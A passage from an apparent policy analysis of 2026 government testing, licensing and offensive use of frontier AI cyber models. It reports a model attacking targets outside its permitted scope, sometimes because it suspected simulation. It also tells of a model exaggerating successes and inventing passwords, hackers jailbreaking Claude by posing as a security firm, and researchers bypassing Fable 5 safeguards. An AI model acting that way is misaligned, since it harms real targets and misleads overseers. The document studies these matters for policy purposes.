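Astra may have attacked partly because it suspected that the targets were simulated. It often pointed out mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that this suspicion may explain some of the attacks, and possibly part of the increase from one model to the next, but they doubt that it explains everything. In some runs, Astra attacked a target that it had earlier described as probably real. In one, it declared a string of characters fake because it was one character too short, but the length was correct.

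OpenAI's own tests gave almost the opposite ranking. OpenAI built a simulation with tempting security systems around a very hard task, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. Both results can be correct, because a model may obey explicit restrictions and still overstep where its instructions are ambiguous. OpenAI measured whether Astra would attack the systems around its test and whether it respected explicit restrictions, while AISI's standard instructions listed the permitted targets without specifically mentioning the internet.

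Souly and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence telling the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten most troublesome scenarios, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These scenarios were unusually likely to lead to attacks, so the rate in everyday use would probably be much lower. But a company may run a model many thousands of times, and even a low rate could still produce some attacks. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers and testers also need to isolate such models from real systems and monitor what they do.

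## 2026: governments use test results to decide who gets the models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government had opposed a wider release of that model, forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer ones, and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Officials were also setting up a formal system that would use test results to decide how much attention each model received. But the most drastic decision of the year was prompted by a private company's report, after government testers had already examined the model.

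### Selected defenders get Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to start first.

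A hospital without access to Mythos Preview could still benefit if the maker of its records software was a partner, because the maker could use the model to find flaws and then send the hospital a fix. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. That figure counts flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. The hospital is safer only once someone has written a fix and the hospital's technicians have installed it.

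White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, when the administration was seeking wider government access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to security concerns and a shortage of computing capacity. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

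### The June executive order

President Trump signed his executive order on AI and security the same day. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The final version shortened the government's review and added the clause stating that the order does not create a mandatory licence, according to the legal website Just Security.

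Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The government also helps choose the "other trusted partners" who receive such a model after officials have had it for up to 30 days.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a review before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, the trusted partners could receive it by 31 March. The order sets no date for everyone else. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, so some small organisations might get a model earlier.

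Under the disclaimer, nobody can read that section of the order as authority for a mandatory licence, but the government kept the powers it already had under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

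Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give access to any foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

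Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers had alarmed officials. The researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

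Anthropic called the findings minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and argued that the same standard would halt new releases by every leading developer. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including one from China and the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards that gave intruders no new abilities. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

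The government's worry was reasonable even if the flaws were trivial. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the stronger hacking abilities from the public, and a small flaw might have been the first sign of a larger one. But the Commerce Department did not publish evidence of a larger flaw, and Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

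Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The timing of the Amazon report offers a simpler explanation but doesn't rule out a political motive.

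### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. The department can also send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

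He cited two legal grounds. The first was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic now needed a licence to serve civilians in Canada, an American ally, as well as Russian intelligence officers.

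The weakest part of the argument was the claim that using a model remotely is an export. The technician types a question and receives an answer, while the model's files stay on computers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which the department would not need if it already had that power.

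Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access could give away some of the technology even if nobody copied the files. A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. For ordinary software, though, the export rules restrict showing a foreign national in the United States the source code that programmers write but not the compiled version that computers run, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the compiled version. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not be enough to make every answer an export.

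The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offered another theory, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a restricted product. An exploit might be an example. This theory would support limiting certain answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The department lifted the order a week later. It could still make the same demand of any American company that offers AI over the internet if it keeps to its reading of the law.

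### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, when Fable 5 had been offline for ten days, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The heads of the British NCSC and its counterparts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand signed the warning, along with officials from CISA and the NSA.

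The agencies told company leaders to install software fixes faster, replace outdated systems, restrict access to important ones and rehearse for a break-in. They also urged organisations to use AI for defence, which was harder while one of the strongest models was unavailable. They did not ask anyone to limit a model, and made no promises about their own countries' cyber operations. Most of the agencies belong to larger organisations that also gather signals intelligence.

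The warning implies that controlling access can only give defenders more time. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* estimates that open-weight models have trailed the leading companies' models by about six to eight months. On that estimate, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview between October and December 2026. Defenders who had Mythos Preview from the start had already used a quarter to a third of their lead when Fable 5 was released, about two months after Mythos Preview was announced. The estimate is rough, and an average for models in general may not hold for hacking ability.

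Export controls can do little about a model once its files are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain. The June order worked because Anthropic ran Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on computers it controlled.

### The return of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6

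Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June. He let approved organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

The department removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after switching them off. Anthropic was still working with the government to return Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so American infrastructure companies regained the stronger version before many allied defenders did.

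To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which hindered people repairing software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards already in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

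Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for its current and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access, staff to work beside them and computing power for their research.

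OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such government reviews to become permanent. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Licensing in practice

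Several critics concluded that the United States was now licensing frontier models, regardless of what its president had signed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement. Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, developed it in August and again in an October article for Lawfare.

Conner bases his argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) on the order of events. The government offered a voluntary arrangement, forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models ten days later, and two weeks after that asked its competitor OpenAI to delay releasing its own model. OpenAI was free to refuse, but had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Officials then decided when OpenAI could release the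 model widely. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He objects to a president using that power in secret, without authority from Congress or a clear way to challenge the restriction in court.

It is fair to say these models were licensed, but the term overstates how settled the system was. An ordinary licensing law requires every developer to get permission and publishes the conditions for getting it. In June, developers could release a model unless officials intervened, and no published standard helped them predict when that would happen. This was less restrictive than licensing for most companies, but probably worse for the few with the strongest models. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based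 on technical facts.

Officials completed the framework in August but kept it secret, which left the matter unsettled. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test would let developers train a model to do well on it and might show attackers what to try. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the test classified and still publish a rough threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

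### Allies that depend on American models

On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Eleven days later, Europeans lost access to the company's two newest models. Lutnick's order did not name Mythos Preview, but it showed that an agreement with an American company gives a foreign government little protection. Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

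Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet as a foreign body it fell within the literal terms of the order. Kessler said that even other American agencies had not reviewed the decision, so Britain probably had little say in it. AISI did not lose its role as a tester for long, and in November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But it depends on American companies to cooperate, and in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

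*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving from open politics into national security. This shift matters more to countries that have no leading developer, because they cannot make the rules or easily find out what they are. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy (2026) examines the consequences for such countries' control over their own AI. He observes that within weeks of creating its "voluntary" system, the American government used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models.

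A health ministry in one of these countries could keep using American models and accept the risk of another sudden withdrawal. It could also install a Chinese open-weight model, which no government could switch off. But the best Chinese model in the July tests completed much less of a simulated attack than the leading American ones, and would probably be less useful for finding flaws. Most countries can't afford the third choice, building a frontier model at home. The ministry might sensibly keep an open-weight model as a backup, so that its technicians could continue working if they lost access to the American models.

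RANE, a risk-analysis company, warns that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. A 19-day withdrawal may not drive many customers away, but the possibility of another gives them a reason to look for alternatives.

### Restraint or advantage

This can be called restraint partly because the government held back American companies in a race it wanted them to win, and American users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The government also objected to a wider release of Mythos Preview when faster adoption might have strengthened American businesses. The delay gave software makers time to repair flaws in programs people use worldwide. A hospital in Lyon that uses one of these programs is safer after the repair, even if its technicians never get access to Mythos 5. The government lifted its most severe restriction within three weeks, after Anthropic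 changed its safeguards and accepted conditions.

The other reading is based on who received access and when. In April the administration sought more use of Mythos while opposing its spread to other organisations. In June it restricted access by nationality and restored access to American infrastructure companies first. Under the executive order, the government may see a covered model before anyone else outside the company. Trump presented the order as part of an effort to strengthen "our global AI dominance". On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which governments usually regard as a danger to themselves as well as their rivals, and which they try to keep from spreading while holding on to their own.

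It is unclear whether the order also restrains the government that imposed it. The order says that the government's early access should be subject to requirements on "use", but officials have not published those requirements. They could stop the NSA from using a developer's model against foreign networks, or they could only protect the developer's trade secrets. A foreign government therefore has to assume that American agencies may use the models for cyber operations.

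Based on the public evidence, the 2026 measures restricted American companies but left the American government free to keep its advantage. They still protected people in other countries, because software fixes reach users abroad even when those users can't access the models. But China would have little reason to treat the measures as a concession in its talks with Washington, since American agencies could still do everything they could do before.

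## Why governments test for abilities they want limited

If a test shows that an AI model can break into a company's network, officials can use the result to decide whether the public should have the model, hospitals can treat it as a warning, and spy agencies can use it to choose a tool. There is good public evidence for the protective motives and much less for the offensive one, partly because agencies publicise their warnings and keep their operations secret.

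### Release decisions, warnings and forecasts

Officials most often say they test models to decide how a developer should release them and with what safeguards. CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

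But some of the rules don't suit this motive well. Under the June executive order, officials may or may not tell a developer how its model did on the NSA's classified test, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A developer can't strengthen its safeguards against a weakness it doesn't know about. In August the White House also told developers that the voluntary testing programme would leave out open-weight models, DiMolfetta reports. CAISI can test those models once their files are public, but by then the result cannot affect the release.

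American agencies have also disagreed about who should do the testing. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, in which the administration seemed to favour the spy agencies. In June, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it continue. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that published tests help other researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models. CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but both models are Chinese, so these assessments don't show whether it could still publish findings on American ones.

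Warning defenders is the easiest motive to document because the warnings are public. In June, the Five Eyes agencies told company boards that having security controls was "not enough" and that boards had to be confident the controls would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

Tests of closed models also show governments what abilities attackers may soon be able to download. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, completed AISI's weakly defended range about three months after Claude Mythos Preview did, so a government that tested only downloadable models would have had that much less warning.

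### Britain tries the models on its own code

Governments can also use the models to find flaws in their own systems. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a June 2026 trial. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the ministry that runs AISI, held weekly sessions for teams from nine government organisations. The teams used frontier models to search code the government had already published.

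In a month the teams recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes staff time, and departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had guarded against them. The critical weaknesses could have let an outsider get past a login, see private data or run code on a government system. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

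One team passed each body of code through six AI stages, each checking the conclusions of the stage before, and a person then checked every line. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results to the models as leads. The models could trace a weakness from one service into another, which the ordinary tools could not.

The organisers concluded that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws. They also found that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well if people divided the task sensibly. If that holds more widely, keeping the best model from attackers would protect defenders less than the release debates assumed, at least for this kind of work, and defenders would lose less by having to use the second-best model.

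The models produced possible flaws faster than people could check them. The published account doesn't compare the teams with human experts working without AI, so it can't show how much the models added. A second phase will cover code that the government has not published. This phase will be harder to decide on than the first, because departments may have to show that code to the companies that run the models.

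### Tools for a government's own hackers

American officials have been fairly open about wanting AI for cyber operations. Under a national security directive issued in June, intelligence and defence agencies must form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay, DiMolfetta reports. In 2025 Congress had set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific region and $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI.

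Cyber Command received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the command was building systems that could switch between models, including Chinese open-weight ones if its operators wanted them. He said the command would never release a tool that worked without human oversight. When asked about civilian targets, he said that if the command trained a model "to go hack an entire country", it would know in advance about hospitals and schools, and existing military rules would apply.

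The NSA's use of Mythos is less clear. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the agency first tried the model on its own systems, then used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's. It cites a June Financial Times report that the agency had begun to explore offensive uses. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) says that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, and that the newspaper's sources thought the model would help it enter networks in countries such as China or Iran. In August The New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

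None of these reports establishes that the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation. They rely largely on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the work. But testing how well a model spots weaknesses in a Chinese network is also an evaluation, and its purpose is clearly offensive.

Britain's AI testers may also work more closely with its cyber operators than their separate offices suggest. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). They could be using it only for defence, since GCHQ includes the NCSC, but outsiders can't check.

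Some commentators want companies to take a larger part in such operations. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in Just Security, Bearman (2026) argues that rivals will not wait to use AI as a weapon, and that American government and industry should build a lead together. He also proposes safeguards. For example, if an AI operation went beyond its planned limits, officials would have to tell several congressional committees and make as much public as they could. Bearman thinks the problems with current AI agents justify caution for now. His proposal would make American operations more accountable to Congress, but a foreign government would probably pay more attention to the aim of building an American lead.

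### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of a state apparently using AI in this way. It said a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got the model to comply by claiming that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences.

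Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The group broke into only a small number of its targets. The model exaggerated its successes and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Several security researchers doubted how much the campaign proved. Anthropic published few of the technical traces that other defenders would need to confirm the intrusions, and none of its evidence for blaming China. The hackers mostly used widely available tools. The figure of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret, because a model can carry out thousands of routine steps while a person makes the few choices that matter. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and had a commercial interest in the story, although admitting that spies had misused its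 product reflected poorly on the company. China's embassy in Washington said China was not involved.

Just Security notes that Anthropic could find and stop the group only because the hackers used a model that the company ran itself. The same is true of an earlier case cited in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026). Microsoft found in 2024 that a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models to research satellite communications and radar and to help with simple programming.

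The public record therefore overrepresents foreign hackers who used American companies' services. Groups that run open-weight models don't appear in such reports, and no American company has published a comparable report about the NSA. The cases show that rivals' use of AI is a real reason to test models, but not which country uses AI most.

### Knowing what to ask for in talks

A government that wants to limit AI-enabled attacks needs to know which abilities are dangerous and what a violation would look like. Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In 1957 the United States exploded a bomb underground in Nevada, and seismologists recorded the shock waves. The next year, Western and Soviet experts used such data to design a network of monitoring stations to police a ban on nuclear tests. More American explosions that autumn showed that bombs were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the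 experts had thought. The United States then asked to revise the plan, and Soviet negotiators accused it of going back on what the experts had agreed.

Both sides learned something from those explosions about what a treaty could verify, and the explosions also helped the United States improve its weapons. Tests of AI models could inform talks in the same way. For instance, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets nobody had given it, which is the kind of accident that the channel between Washington and Beijing might have to deal with. This motive is plausible, but there is little public evidence that either government has used its test results to prepare for talks.

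### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

A test may also reveal a previously unknown flaw that the NSA's defenders would want repaired but its spies might want to keep secret. The United States settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the first Trump administration published in November 2017.

An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to the process, for which the NSA is the secretariat. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If the agencies disagree about what to do, a board from ten departments and agencies tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it would be to spies and the police,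 and the effect on companies and allies. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider it within a year.

The board includes the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, so the NSA can't outvote everyone. But the NSA handles the paperwork and usually knows the most about the flaw. The health department has no permanent seat, although hospitals may depend on the software. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can also keep a flaw out of the process. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023 and did not say how many it kept secret.

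A government's decision to keep a software flaw secret has already contributed to an attack on hospitals. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, and told the company only after someone had stolen the agency's exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used the exploit to disrupt at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA was not solely responsible, because many of the trusts could have avoided infection by installing the patch, but its secrecy had left hospitals exposed for years to anyone else who found the flaw.

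Keeping a flaw makes more sense if nobody else is likely to find it. If outsiders discover a share r of a stock of secret flaws each year, the share still secret after t years is

(1 − r)^t

RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that others would discover about 5.7% of one collection of zero-days each year. At that rate, three-quarters would still be secret after five years. If AI raised the rate to 50%, a number chosen only for illustration, about 3% would still be secret, and an agency that kept the whole collection would mostly be leaving its own country's hospitals open to attacks by others.

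AI therefore strengthens the case for repairing flaws. Spies may also lose less when a flaw is disclosed, because they can use a model to look for another. The number of flaws could be a larger problem. A board that debates flaws one by one could not keep up with even a small fraction of what the partners in Project Glasswing found in two months, so officials would need a general rule for flaws that models find. If the rule were to report them unless someone made a strong case for secrecy, foreign governments would have more reason to believe that the tests were defensive.

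### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 a similar conflict arose over weaknesses in encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method can affect every product that uses it. No single company can fix it, and replacing the method can take years.

Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in this area. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the government made some of this public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from that day. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three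 federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

The two notices can both be right. A spy can record an encrypted message now and read it years later, after someone has broken the encryption method. This matters a great deal to an agency that must keep secrets for decades. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's notice urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and should resist quantum computers.

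The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

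In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They defended the testing by saying that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act."

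The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people still use. She objects to slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common in her field. In July another cryptographer, Matthew Green, said there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already changing its encryption and could still test the replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026).

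Green's argument is strongest for the new methods. A better attack on the old ones mainly helps attackers, although it also helps hospitals judge whether they have one year or ten to replace them. A short pause might be sensible if it kept the details from thieves while organisations replaced the old methods. It would do little good if Chinese researchers were making the same discoveries, and the public evidence does not show whether they are.

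If the reports are right, the government wanted American companies to stop developing an ability, a kind of limit it has otherwise avoided. The NSA had a defensive reason to ask for this, but it also breaks codes. If a small team had done the work in close contact with the agency, the NSA would have been among the first to learn of any new weakness. The NSA has called for vulnerable encryption to be replaced, which would close the weaknesses and so counts against the suspicion that it mainly wanted to exploit them. It could still exploit them until the replacement is complete.

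### The comparison with biological defence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a precedent for governments that study a weapon while opposing its use. Members may not develop or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. Few people would call that hypocritical, and a government that refused to do such tests would leave its citizens less protected.

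This defence has limits even in biology. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how it worked. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said both projects were defensive. Critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention also bans devices for delivering germs as weapons, and that the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations to other members. American officials would have had reason to be alarmed if they had found the same projects in Russia, because the Soviet Union had secretly run an enormous weapons programme after joining the convention, partly disguised as civilian research.

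AI testing is harder to defend in this way, because the members of the convention gave up biological weapons and no major power has given up cyber operations. The NSA's testers work for an agency that breaks into foreign networks, whereas an American vaccine researcher has no colleagues who are allowed to spread anthrax abroad. An inspector could also judge a vaccine laboratory by how much anthrax it holds, since it needs far less than an army would, but quantity doesn't help with AI because one copy of a model can serve both a defender and an attacker.

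The comparison does work for a narrower promise. If Britain and the United States agreed never to disable hospitals, testing whether a model could disable one would serve much the same purpose as testing a vaccine, because the governments would be studying an act they had renounced. The charge of hypocrisy would then be fair only if they broke the promise.

### How a test looks to a rival

A British hospital manager can read AISI's December results as a warning, while an official in Beijing who knows that a branch of Britain's signals-intelligence agency reviewed the design of the test network could read them as a successful weapons trial. Both could reach these conclusions without misunderstanding the report.

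The official can learn more from what a test targets and how its results are handled than from the score. A simulated network that could belong to any company is less alarming than a copy of China's railway control system. The official will also be reassured if the testers report the flaws they find to the software's makers and warn the public. If the results go only to an intelligence agency, a cautious rival will assume that the agency intends to use them. On this evidence, AISI's published tests look more defensive than the NSA's classified ones, but the official has to plan for both.

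Governments could publish more about how they test, who receives the results and what happens to any flaws the tests uncover. They could also let foreign experts run some of the same tests. These steps would make it easier to recognise a defensive programme and harder to exaggerate a rival's abilities. Governments would still have to keep some details of the tests secret. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual declarations for a similar purpose since the 1980s, though for most of that time fewer than half took part.

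A government can be fully open about one test and still run another in secret, and its openness doesn't show what it will do with a model that passes. Even if AISI published everything about its ranges, Chinese officials would still have read in The New York Times that the NSA was trying out Mythos to find weaknesses in China's networks.

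## Whether AI-enabled attacks can be deterred

Chinese officials who read that report might also become more cautious. A government that expects the NSA to find a way into its networks has a reason to hesitate before it shuts down American hospitals. Such deterrence needs no treaty or inspectors, so it avoids the difficulties that have defeated proposals to ban cyber weapons. But it works only if the victim can find and hurt the attacker, or has defences good enough to make the attack pointless.

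### Punishment and denial

A government deters by punishment when it threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, with sanctions, criminal charges, a cyber operation of its own or military force. It deters by denial when it makes an attack so unlikely to work that attackers don't try. A hospital that keeps offline backups of its patient records contributes to denial, because an intruder who locks the originals has little leverage.

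In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2016) argues that the Cold War nuclear standoff, which many people associate with deterrence, is a misleading model for cyberspace. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack, but it can deter hostile acts in cyberspace only imperfectly, as it does crime. Nye also describes two other influences that can discourage an attacker. The first is entanglement, which means that an attack would harm the attacker's own interests as well as the victim's. The second is norms, which can damage the reputation of an attacker who violates them. In a later essay, *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, he suggests that entanglement can influence China but probably has little effect on North Korea, which trades much less with the rest of the world.

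An attacker who weighs gains against losses will hold back when

s × V < C + q × F

The attacker's expected gain is s × V, where s is the chance that the attack succeeds and V is what success is worth to the attacker. C is the cost of trying. The expected penalty is q × F, where F is the penalty and q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and imposes it. Denial mainly lowers s, while a threat of punishment raises q × F.

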